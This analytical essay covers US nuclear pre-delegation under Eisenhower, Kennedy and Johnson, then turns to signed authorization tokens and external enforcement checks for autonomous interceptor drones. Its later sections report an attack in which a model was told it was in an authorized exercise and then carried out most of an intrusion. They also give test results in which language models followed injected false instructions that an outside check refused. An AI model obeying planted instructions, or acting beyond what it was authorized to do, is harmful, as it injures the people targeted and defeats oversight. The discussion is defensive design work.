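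Advance permission was of little use to commanders who did not have the weapons. Two weeks before he signed the air defense authorization, Eisenhower had issued a directive to transfer the entire stockpile automatically to military units in an emergency. Belk points out in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* that this made it more urgent to decide how the military might use the weapons.

The air defense permission soon became public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran the continental air defenses, told *U.S. News and World Report* that he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft without calling Washington. When *The New York Times* reported this a year later, the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked for an explanation. The Pentagon had approved the interview but had since withdrawn its permission to discuss the subject. Partridge had disregarded the withdrawal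 because he was unsure from its wording whether it applied to his command. He was contrite, and the Pentagon wrote a clearer rule.

A more serious confusion arose during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The rules for defending Florida allowed only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, the air defense commander, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this overrode his advance authority, and warned them that most batteries of Nike-Hercules, an antiaircraft missile, had no conventional warheads. The Chiefs repeated that the defense of Florida was to be non-nuclear unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. A day later, the Army general in their war room was still asking whether it was "a fact" that the batteries had so few conventional warheads. This was mostly true, with two such warheads at each of 34 sites. The battalion on its way to Florida carried only conventional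 warheads, so it could follow the order. But the Chiefs had restricted Gerhart's advance authority before their own staff knew which warheads his units had.

### The authorization of May 1957

Eisenhower's second authorization went well beyond air defense. A February 1957 draft, summarized in Wellerstein (2020), *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, allowed a commander to use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president, or if he judged that time and circumstances did not permit one. He could not use them against a minor attack or to protect minor forces. He had to limit the number and size of the weapons to what was necessary, strike only military targets, and report their use to the president immediately. Wellerstein considers the circumstances "very broad", since a hostile attack almost anywhere would have met them.

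On 15 May two State Department officials, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, recommended accepting advance authority for SAC's commander in case a nuclear attack prevented contact with the president. Eisenhower approved the authorization a week later. According to Lay, it added three purposes to air defense:

- defending the United States against attack from the sea
- defending American forces abroad and in international waters against forces of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc"
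- retaliating for a nuclear attack on the continental United States

The new provisions would not take effect until the Department of Defense had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them.

This took about two years, and Eisenhower used the time to tighten the wording. Burr (2001), a National Security Archive analyst who edited many of the declassified papers, describes a meeting on 27 June 1958 at which the president reviewed a draft. Eisenhower thought that giving the authority to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out", though he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected them to leak anyway, and feared that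 allied governments would then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces.

The meeting produced a compromise. Commanders defending American forces on foreign soil could not use nuclear weapons if doing so violated agreements with the host country, but the State Department would review those agreements and try to change any that stopped the forces from defending themselves.

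In December 1958 Eisenhower again raised the question of rank, saying he did not want commanders to pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval, according to the National Security Archive. On 2 November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, that the wording of the instructions must not give the commanders too much license. He insisted on approving any further guidance about obtaining consent for nuclear use, and asked Gates to brief the commanders so that they would all understand the instructions the same way. Feaver and Geers report that he also told Gates in the letter that he had written parts of the instructions himself.

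Accounts differ on whether approval came in January 1959 or late 1959. The general instructions are dated from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960 because Eisenhower kept revising them. The Joint Chiefs drew up separate orders to the heads of SAC, European Command and Atlantic Command around December 1959.

### The terms of the permission

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* is a censored copy of SAC's order. It permits "Authorizing Commanders" to use nuclear weapons when "urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or someone acting for him. These commanders headed unified commands, which combined forces from several services, or specified commands such as SAC, which had one broad mission. Where necessary, the 1957 authorization could extend down to commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no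 lower. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven unified and specified commanders had such authority.

The August 1958 draft defined an attack as a "major hostile assault" that put the country's security, or major American forces, in immediate and grave danger. Burr lists the later text's examples: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air or missile attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. Border incidents and minor clashes did not count.

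Each commander had to ensure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". SAC's order required its commander to authenticate an attack before retaliating, using procedures that the president had approved. Censors removed the procedures from the released copy of that order but left some of them in the order to Atlantic Command, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. It told the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communications were impossible.

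The permission lasted "only until it is possible to communicate with" the president or his successor. The Atlantic order also told the commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The instructions therefore allowed for the president to regain contact after the attack had begun, though only aircraft could be recalled.

The clearest public statement of the limits on targets is *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (Bundy, 1964), in which McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarized the instructions then in force. It describes four situations.

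| Situation | Contact with the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Not required if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not required if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
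| Nuclear attack on the United States that calls for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The commander had the most freedom where his weapons would do the least damage to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. The fourth situation, such as a war over Berlin, was among the most likely ways for a nuclear war to start. The instructions put Soviet territory off limits in that situation, which was meant to keep a battle in Europe from automatically becoming an attack on the Soviet homeland.

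### Silence as evidence

The Atlantic order let a commander treat the loss of all communications as evidence of an attack. How good that evidence is depends on how often communications fail for other reasons. If *a* is the chance that an attack silences every link on a given day, and *f* is the chance that every link fails that day from some other cause, then the chance that silence means an attack is

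*a* / (*a* + *f*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an attack on a day of crisis, *a*, is one in 10,000. If all the links fail from other causes on one day in 1,000, an attack is the cause of silence only about 9 percent of the time. If they fail on one day in 100,000, it is the cause about 91 percent of the time. The order to prepare and try every possible link was therefore a safeguard, because each independent link makes silence without an attack rarer. It would help less if one storm, power failure or act of sabotage could cut several links at once.

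A single nuclear explosion is harder to interpret. In January 1963, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. An accident near Washington could have produced a nuclear detonation and cut off contact with the president, the two signs a commander was looking for.

### Where the wording stayed loose

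In September 1958 Lay found several weaknesses in the draft instructions. One example of an attack in the draft was a submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged, although the draft's definition of an attack required a major assault. Burr's summary of the later text mentions only a submarine that launches missiles, so the drafters may have dropped the port example. The draft also allowed a commander to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft attacking American forces belonged to the Sino-Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern war, it might instead belong to a country in the region.

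Lay raised another problem with the provision for defending forces abroad. The draft let commanders strike all elements of the attacking forces, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory, and Lay observed that with long-range weapons this could amount to retaliation. Bundy's 1964 summary rules out attacks on the Soviet Union in such a case. The provision had evidently been narrowed by then, most likely under Eisenhower, because Johnson understood his instructions to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

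The 1958 draft also weakened a protection for allies. For one purpose, which censors have redacted, the 1957 authorization had required "the consent of the country sovereign over the territory involved". The 1958 draft required only compliance with any applicable agreements, so the commander no longer needed the consent of a country that had no such agreement with the United States.

Eisenhower knowingly left commanders wide room to answer conventional attacks with nuclear weapons. Apart from a reference to missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. In Burr's example, if Warsaw Pact troops suddenly overran American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons and the American commander in Europe could not get a decision from the president in time, he could have responded with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations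 about this, but it was consistent with NATO's plans, which called for early nuclear use in a major European war. He also thought the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves, and he was willing to run the risk.

### Kennedy keeps the letters

The permission carried over to the next president without a new signature. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that on 19 January 1961, the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed John F. Kennedy the book containing the advance authorizations. Eleven days later Bundy, then Kennedy's adviser, warned him in writing that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

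Kennedy left the instructions in force, neither revoking Eisenhower's letters nor issuing new ones under his own name. Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, explains that Kennedy worried about his standing with the military if he overruled a revered general. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, had no doubt that he could order an attack if he lost contact with Kennedy. Power held that command during the Cuban missile crisis, when SAC had many communications problems, and Blair believes the country came closer to launching an attack on Power's orders than anyone realized at the time. Blair cites no document for that judgment, and although the declassified papers show that the instructions were in force, they do not show that Power considered such an order.

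Feaver and Geers add that General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Europe, received authority during the crisis to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

McNamara concluded after the crisis that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports. He thought only the president should decide whether to launch in response to an apparent attack. Fourteen months later he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, and the released papers do not explain the change.

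### Johnson and Furtherance

Johnson approved the updated instructions, now code-named Furtherance, on 26 March 1964. At a briefing three weeks earlier, his military aide had noted that if commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would take charge, followed by McNamara. But there was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or "other person empowered to act", so it required agreement on who that person was.

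That autumn, Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the election, talked publicly about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. On 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct his denial.

The Furtherance instructions stayed in force for another four years, although officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon corresponded about their problems from 1965 to 1967. On 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings on Vietnam, the new Secretary of Defense, Clark Clifford, brought Johnson three changes. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) records them:

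- Under the existing orders, an attack on the United States called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Under the new ones, the response could go to either country and could be limited, in case the attack was small or accidental.
- Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The existing plan called for a nuclear reply.
- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one.

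Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, said, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day. The second document summarized nuclear agreements with foreign governments. Some commanders were also told how to pass on their "personal authority" if they were unavailable. Eisenhower had treated the possibility that a commander might be unavailable mainly as a reason for caution. The Pentagon briefed the commanders on 4 November, and the instructions took effect later, on a date that censors have removed.

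Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, concludes that before these changes even a conventional attack would have brought a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China. The notes do not quite support this. They list the full response and the nuclear reply to a conventional attack as separate points and do not describe the second as a full strike. In his 1964 summary, Bundy wrote that the reply to an assault on forces abroad would be limited to the hostile forces. Even so, if the Soviet Union had attacked and killed the president, the standing orders called for destroying China too, whether or not it had taken part.

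The nuclear war plan had already dealt with that problem. In 1960 General David Shoup of the Marine Corps objected that it was unfair to attack China if it had done nothing, and a later version of the plan let the president exclude individual countries. According to Burr, the 1964 instructions apparently did not give this option to commanders acting without a president. NATO also moved away from an automatic nuclear response in 1967, a year before the instructions did the same.

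### After 1968

Johnson's staff left the Furtherance papers for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. No released document shows whether Nixon changed the instructions. Feaver and Geers write that in 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the advance permissions, but do not say that it did so. The National Security Archive cites studies by Blair indicating that pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s. If both reports are right, the government either withdrew only part of the authority or later restored some of it.

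The record since then consists mostly of refusals to comment and anonymous remarks. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that in 1998 a senior official would not discuss the subject, while other sources said that some elements of pre-delegation still existed. When a review panel released the 1959 and 1960 instructions in 2001, the Pentagon apparently insisted on withholding passages because they related to current war plans. This could mean that part of the old permission survived, or only that the plans still used similar procedures. Burr suggests that later programs to preserve presidential succession in a nuclear war may have replaced pre-delegation.

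### The case for advance permission

Pre-delegation is an answer to decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Blair reports that several top secret American studies found that a small number of Soviet weapons could decapitate the United States. Missiles from submarines near the coast might have destroyed Washington in about six minutes, before anyone had warned the president. An enemy that knew such an attack would leave American forces without orders would have a strong reason to try it. Giving a general in Nebraska the authority to retaliate removes much of that reason.

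But deterrence works only if the enemy suspects that such a general exists. The United States hid the instructions so thoroughly that even the analysts who wrote some top secret studies of vulnerable communications could not discuss them. Feaver and Geers recognize that some publicity helps deterrence, while too much detail helps an enemy defeat the arrangement. Federal law also appeared to require presidents to publish their delegations of authority in the official register, but they never published these.

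Feaver and Geers make the legal case for pre-delegation by comparing it with two alternatives. The first relies on the line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. A nuclear attack could kill or isolate most of these people, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. The second passes command automatically from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the senior surviving officers. This would be faster, but the Supreme Court might find it unconstitutional. If communication links failed and recovered several times, several people could also each believe they were in charge. Pre-delegation avoids the legal objection because the commander carries out an order that the elected president has already given.

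Blair writes that Soviet leaders rejected pre-delegation as foreign to a political system built on central control. Instead, they dug deep bunkers, built a "dead hand" to automate retaliation and, like the United States, prepared to launch on warning of an attack. None of these was obviously safer than pre-delegation. Launch on warning exposes a country to false alarms, and an automated system can also act on bad information. A general who has lost contact with national leaders can at least wait, look for more evidence and decide that something is wrong.

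### The case against

Everyone who wrote the instructions had to guess when they would be used. If the conditions were too narrow, the commander might be unable to respond to an attack nobody had foreseen. Wider conditions left more to his judgment, which might differ from the president's. Feaver and Geers point out that an officer may feel pressure to use his weapons before he loses them, whereas a civilian leader might accept the loss of a division or a base to keep a war from spreading.

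Some commanders held views of their authority that did not come from any document. General Curtis LeMay, Power's predecessor at SAC, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. According to Bundy's summary, a commander could act before the first blow only against an imminent missile attack from the sea. During the Cuban crisis, Power threatened another nuclear power by sending the order for SAC's high state of alert to his subordinate commanders uncoded, apparently on purpose, so that the Soviets would probably hear it. Neither episode establishes that a general would have broken his instructions, but they suggest that Eisenhower was right to want the commanders briefed on the spirit of the text as well as its letter.

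Standing permissions also become outdated. The 1964 wording still treated a conventional attack much as Eisenhower had in the 1950s, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. By 1968 a nuclear reply would have risked the destruction of American cities. The permission had no end date to force a review, and it lasted through three presidencies, including that of Kennedy, who would not put his own name to it.

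Taking the authority back would have been difficult in a war. On paper, it ended as soon as the commander could communicate with the president, but the commander had to recognize that communication was possible again. He would also have had to be sure that the person speaking over a barely working line was entitled to give orders. The end of his authority could prevent another attack, and the president could recall bombers, but missiles already in flight could not be recalled.

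### Advance permission and coded locks

Eisenhower issued his instructions before the United States had coded locks on its weapons. A commander who had the weapons could use them, restrained only by his obedience to the written conditions. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, while Eisenhower's letter to the American commander there remained in force. The two policies were compatible only if the commander, or someone he could reach, held the enable codes.

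If the codes were only in Washington, the permission would be useless in the emergency for which Eisenhower gave it, because the attack that cut commanders off from the president would also cut them off from the codes. If the codes were at a commander's headquarters, the commander could use the weapons in that emergency, but could also use them in violation of the permission's terms. The lock checks only whether the code is correct, not whether the president is dead, whether the attack is real or whether the commander has tried every way of reaching the president.

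The officers below the commander could not check these things either. A crew tests an order by its codes, and Feaver and Geers point to the danger that his codes would be valid even if he broke the terms of his permission. The crew would be following its procedures when it obeyed him. Two-person control in the launch center would not help much, since both officers would see the same convincing message.

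A lock is still useful under these conditions because it restrains everyone who does not have the code. A pilot, a missile crew or a thief could not use a locked weapon just because a commander in another country had permission to release it. When the commander keeps the codes at his headquarters, the system depends on his integrity and that of the staff who guard the codes, instead of on thousands of people in the field.

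Before the Minuteman change of 1977, a SAC commander acting on his own authority would have needed only to send the crews a convincing order. Afterwards he would also have needed the enable code, but if his own command center held it, the new lock restrained only the crews. The reported plan to revoke advance permissions dates from 1976, but no available evidence connects it to the Minuteman change.

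The president could have reduced the conflict by giving a commander fewer codes, or only part of one. Some locks accepted separate codes for separate groups of weapons, so a commander permitted only to defend his own forces could in principle have held codes for short-range weapons and none for missiles that reached Moscow. Or two headquarters could each have held half a code, so that a second general had to agree. With either arrangement, the locks would have physically enforced part of the written permission, but the commander would have had fewer usable weapons or depended on another link that had to survive the attack. The public record does not show whether the United States ever matched the codes to the permissions.

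## What a token for an autonomous force would have to check

Eisenhower's instructions had no device to enforce their terms, but a signed token would let the lock enforce the terms of the permission. An enforcement point in an autonomous weapon would compare each proposed attack with the limits in the token.

### An invented mission

Suppose an air defense unit protects a power station with six interceptor drones, each of which can shoot at several targets before it lands to reload. Enemy attack drones arrive too quickly for an officer to approve every shot, so the officers give permission in advance through a signed token. The token limits the interceptors to an area 20 km by 20 km, the next six hours, one class of target (propeller-driven attack drones) and at most 12 engagements. The target must also be flying toward the power station. Any two of three designated officers must sign the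 token. The example and all its numbers are invented.

### Writing and signing the permission

The order starts in ordinary language, and software has to turn it into fields that a machine can compare with a proposed attack. In *AuthGuard-R*, the design for robots that language models control, the token has 13 fields, including the robot's identity, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, conditions that must hold at the time, an expiry time and a one-time number. A language model may draft the contents, but a fixed program checks the format and a person confirms the result. If the order is ambiguous, the operator has to clarify it before signing.

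The software then encodes the fields in one standard way and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole text, which the officers sign. If anyone later widens the box to 30 km, the hash changes and the old signatures no longer match. For this reason, *AuthGuard-R* ties every approval to the exact version of the mission. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to laboratory instruments, making an operator's confirmation of a hazardous step valid only for one task with one set of parameters.

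Requiring two signatures out of three is a compromise between "always" and "never". Suppose each officer has a 90 percent chance of being available and a 1 percent chance of having their key used to sign something improper, either by the officer in bad faith or by someone who has stolen it. Suppose also that the three are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough officers are available | Chance of an improper permission |
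|---|---|---|
| One designated officer | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |

Requiring signatures from any two of three officers is better than relying on a single officer on both counts, but only if the officers are independent. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, propose counting the separately controlled groups whose cooperation an action needs, instead of signatures. If one administrator can issue new keys for all three officers, that administrator can produce any two signatures alone. If the administrator has the same 1 percent chance of acting improperly as each officer, the total risk rises from 0.03 percent to about 1.03 percent, which cancels the benefit of the second signature.

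Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, applied their method to a model of the company's own protocol. An action normally required five separately controlled groups, but three were enough after someone replaced a certificate. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and they did not test a deployed system. Still, the result shows why any count of who can authorize an attack should include the administrator of the officers' keys.

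Officers who sign before launch approve a class of attacks rather than a particular one. For designated kinds of attack, Blycha and colleagues propose getting consent at the moment of attack instead. Each officer would have a separately administered device that held one share of a credential and released it only if the device's own check allowed the attack. The weapon could proceed once enough shares were combined. This is closer to the missile launch centers' votes than signing before launch is, because the officers act when the weapon is about to be used. It also needs a working link and enough time for an answer, and an attack drone flying at 50 meters per second covers a kilometer in 20 seconds.

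### Loading the token

Before launch, the unit loads the token into the enforcement point on each drone. This component has to sit between the AI that proposes attacks and the circuit that fires the weapon. It verifies the signatures with the officers' public keys, which technicians installed earlier. It also checks that the identity in the token matches the drone's own and that nobody has already used or revoked the one-time number. The drone's identity has to come from its own hardware, because an attacker could rewrite a name that arrives over the network.

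*AuthGuard-R* lets the enforcement point verify the signatures once and keep the result in protected memory. Before each action, the enforcement point has to check only details that can change, such as the time and place. This matters for an interceptor, which may have only seconds to fire.

The limit of 12 engagements is hard to enforce because it applies to the group, while each drone does its own checking. If all six drones counted to 12 separately, they could attack 72 times. The unit could instead give each drone a token for two engagements, which would cap the total at 12. But a drone that had used both would have to stop even if another, on the quiet side of the box, still had two left, and any engagements left on a drone that crashed would be lost. A common counter would let any drone use any remaining engagement, but the drones would have to agree on the count before each one, over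 links that an enemy may jam.

The same difficulty appears in software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unsolved problems, which are enforcement while an agent is running and "aggregation bounds", which concern the combined effect of actions that are each permitted.

### The check before each attack

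When the AI proposes an attack, the enforcement point tests every condition, and all of them must hold:

*permit* = *machine* AND *time* AND *area* AND *class* AND *count* AND *course*

Two hours into the mission, drone 3 proposes to attack a target 13 km east and 18 km north of the southwest corner of the box. Its sensors classify the target as a propeller-driven attack drone flying toward the power station, and drone 3 has used one of its two engagements. Every condition holds, so the enforcement point closes the firing circuit. A few minutes later, the AI proposes a similar target 20.4 km east of the corner. The enforcement point blocks the attack because the target is outside the box, however dangerous it is.

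Even a simple field needs careful definition. Suppose a target is 600 meters inside the box's eastern edge and flying out at 50 meters per second. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds to catch it, the engagement begins inside the box and ends 400 meters outside. The officers must decide whether the edge applies to the start or the end of an engagement, and likewise for the six-hour limit. A 1 km margin inside every edge would settle the question for the area, but would shrink the usable box from 400 to 324 square kilometers.

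The enforcement point also depends on the accuracy of its information. *AuthGuard-R* gives the example of a robot whose location system reports Room 101 while the robot is standing in Room 103. The check then approves an action in the wrong room, although the token and the program are both correct. An enemy could likewise move the interceptors' box by sending false navigation signals, without altering the token.

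The target class is the least certain field, because a drone has to infer it from images, sound or radar. If 1 percent of approved targets are wrongly classified, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrong target in 12 engagements is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent. The token cannot reduce the error rate, but its limit of 12 engagements caps the number of errors.

An autonomous force also needs a separate safety check, because an attack can satisfy every field in the token and still drop wreckage on a hospital. *AuthGuard-R* therefore lets a robot act only if the action passes both an authorization check and an independent safety check, which is similar to Sandia's separation of use control from safety.

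### The record and the end of the permission

After each decision the enforcement point writes a record of the proposed attack, the time, the drone's state and the result. Refusals go into the record too. To make tampering visible, both *AuthGuard-R* and *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* link the records with hashes. If *r*ᵢ is record number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint stored with it is

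*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so altering or removing the fourth record breaks the match for every later record. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute the chain from the beginning, so the drone has to send the latest fingerprint to an outside service periodically. An investigator can trust the log only up to the last fingerprint that arrived. Wu and colleagues add that the people who can cause an action may also control the official account of it. For that reason, the three officers in the example should not run the log server.

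The permission ends for each drone after six hours, when the drone has used all its engagements, or when it receives a revocation. An attacker who sets a drone's clock back by an hour gains an extra hour. A drone that restarts from an old copy of its memory may lose track of the engagements it has used. *AuthGuard-R* addresses this memory problem with stable storage or a counter that can only increase. Random one-time numbers do not help if the drone loses its record of which ones it has received.

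A drone also needs some actions it can still take after its permission ends. *AuthGuard-R* blocks ordinary actions when a token expires or a component fails, but a separate policy allows a few emergency actions, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. Under a similar policy, an interceptor could still fly home and land but could not shoot.

### The fields beside their nuclear counterparts

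Most of the limits in the invented token have a counterpart in American nuclear practice, but people enforced most of the nuclear versions.

| Field in the token | Value in the example | Nuclear counterpart | What enforced the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Six identified drones | A code shared by a group of weapons | The lock in each weapon |
| Condition for attack | Target is flying toward the power station | The kinds of attack described in the 1959 instructions | The commander's judgment |
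| Area | 20 km by 20 km | Soviet territory off limits after an assault on forces abroad | The commander's obedience |
| Target class | Propeller-driven attack drones | Military targets or hostile forces only | The commander's obedience |
| Number | At most 12 engagements | No more weapons than necessary | The commander's judgment |
| Expiry | After six hours | Permission ends when contact with the president returns | The commander's obedience |
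| Signatures | Any two of three officers | The two-person rule | Procedure, and keys too far apart for one person |
| One-time number | Valid for this mission only | New codes after a release | Custodians who recode the locks |

Once a permissive action link is unlocked, the weapon stays unlocked until someone locks it again, wherever the aircraft flies and whatever it attacks. The token limits the area, the targets, the number of attacks and the period in which they are allowed, and it expires without a courier having to bring new codes.

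A commander's advance authority lasted as long as the commander was out of contact with Washington. The interceptors' permission is valid with or without contact, and it ends after six hours either way. The token therefore limits how long an out-of-date permission can last, which the nuclear instructions did not.

Unlike the token, a permissive action link needs no clock, map or camera, so an enemy cannot deceive it about the time, the place or the target. Both are vulnerable to capture. Someone who opens a stolen interceptor cannot forge the officers' signatures, but he may be able to install his own public key or connect the firing circuit directly. The enforcement point would therefore need tamper protection of the kind Sandia developed for warheads, at a price an army could accept for a cheap drone.

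### Why the check belongs outside the AI

The component that proposes an attack should not also decide whether the attack is authorized. Before 1977, Minuteman crews had the enable code in the room with them, so the lock did not restrain them. An AI that interprets its own token is in a similar position, and outsiders may also be able to mislead it.

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, makes this argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He cites a cyberattack, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which attackers linked to a state told a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organizations. Its built-in restraints failed because they relied on the same false information as the rest of the model. Someone who could feed text or images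 to an interceptor's AI might similarly make it act as if the officers had enlarged the box.

*AuthGuard-R* tested this kind of deception on two language models that planned tasks for robots. Each model received a task and then a false instruction, presented, for instance, as text read by a camera or as a transcript of speech. Each model faced 60 trials with fixed false instructions and 60 in which another model revised the false instruction after seeing the reply.

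| Model | Followed a fixed false instruction | Followed a revised false instruction | Unauthorized actions that the check refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

The models differed greatly, but the check refused all 109 unauthorized actions. It applied the same fixed rules in every case and did not judge whether an instruction sounded convincing. In a smaller test, a safety check alone accepted all 11 unauthorized but physically safe actions. The combined checks refused all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions.

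These results support the separation, but they are limited evidence about a weapon in combat. The tasks were civilian, such as delivering packages, and the actions existed only as symbols in software, without a simulator or a physical robot. The attackers were not allowed to tamper with the check. Even if the trials were a random sample of future attacks, 109 refusals in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.7 percent. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the check would block a strike that the officers wanted.

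*Governable AI* (2025) approaches the question with a formal proof. A module outside the AI checks and, if necessary, corrects every command. The paper writes the required property as

∃*qr* ∈ *R*, ∀*c* ∈ *C*: *rectify*(*c*, *qr*, *s*) ∈ *AcceptableCommand*(*s*).

In words, there is a rule *qr* that corrects any command *c* the AI produces in any state *s* to one that is acceptable in that state. The proof holds however clever or deceived the AI is, but only under the paper's premises. For an interceptor, the hard parts are writing a rule that identifies every acceptable attack and measuring the state correctly.

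Even with the check outside the AI, designers must still decide what should happen when a human has to approve an attack. Some systems act unless a person watching objects. Oktenli points out that a fast system can finish before the person reacts, leaving the commander responsible for a decision he never made. He proposes that the system wait a limited time for approval before a serious action and abort if none arrives. Low-risk, reversible actions such as moving a sensor could go ahead without approval. Aborting by default favors "never". If the interceptors needed fresh approval for each shot, an enemy could protect his drones by delaying the officers' answers.

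### Forgery, skipped checks and badly written permissions

A forged token is a failure of cryptography. *AuthGuard-R* proves a limit on this risk:

*P*(unauthorized action accepted) ≤ *P*(forged signature) + *P*(matching hash for a different mission).

With modern signatures and hashes, both terms are too small to exploit in practice, unlike the chance of guessing a four-digit enable code. The proof assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys.

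The proof also assumes that the program carries out its checks correctly, so it doesn't rule out failures of enforcement. Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a bypass, the action avoids the check, as when a technician fires the weapon through a maintenance connector. In the other kind, the action goes through the check, but someone has disabled it, misconfigured it or made it accept false inputs. An engineer looking for these failures would have to list every way to close the interceptor's firing circuit, including software updates, test equipment and emergency overrides, and find out who controls each one. This is similar to Bellovin's search for the one mandatory path in a warhead.

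A check can also approve one action while the machine performs another. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes among proof of an agent's identity, proof that a particular request has permission, and proof that the action carried out is the one requested. An interceptor might receive approval to attack one drone and then switch to another during the chase. To prevent this, the enforcement point would have to tie its approval to the tracked target and check again before the interceptor fires.

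In the remaining kind of failure, a genuine token passes a working check but permits something its signers did not intend. *AuthGuard-R* reports an accidental example. The researchers meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left this condition out of the mission. When a model proposed returning to base, the check accepted the action because the mission as written allowed it. After the researchers added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

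The interceptors' token could have a similar defect. If the software defined "propeller-driven attack drone" as any propeller-driven aircraft of a certain size and speed, the class might include a rescue service's search drone. The officers' signatures would be valid, and the log would show a properly authorized attack. Lay found defects of this kind when he reviewed the nuclear instructions in 1958. A general reading a badly drafted sentence might have guessed what the president meant, but an enforcement point applies the field as written.

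Checks on single actions can also miss the effect of a sequence. Oktenli warns that an autonomous system may combine many permitted steps, such as moving, scanning and opening a connection, into a result that nobody approved. In the invented mission, each of the 12 engagements might be justified on its own, but together they could leave the power station undefended when a larger attack came. The count limits the total number of engagements, but no field in this token covers their order or timing.

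Each failure needs its own remedy. Stronger signatures help prevent forgery but don't protect an unguarded maintenance connector, and neither better signatures nor better hardware corrects a wrong target class. To correct that error, the officers need time to read the permission in a form they understand, and probably a rehearsal against recorded flights of friendly, civilian and enemy aircraft.

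### How far the proposals have come

The 2026 proposals closest to a working token are for civilian machines or software. *AuthGuard-R* has about 1,800 lines of working code, which its researchers have run only in the symbolic tests described above. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* also has a prototype, which no independent expert has audited. It treats the gateway that makes the decisions as partly trusted and does not cover an attacker taking over the gateway, which is one of the main dangers for a weapon that may fall into enemy hands. Zhu and colleagues have published only a specification.

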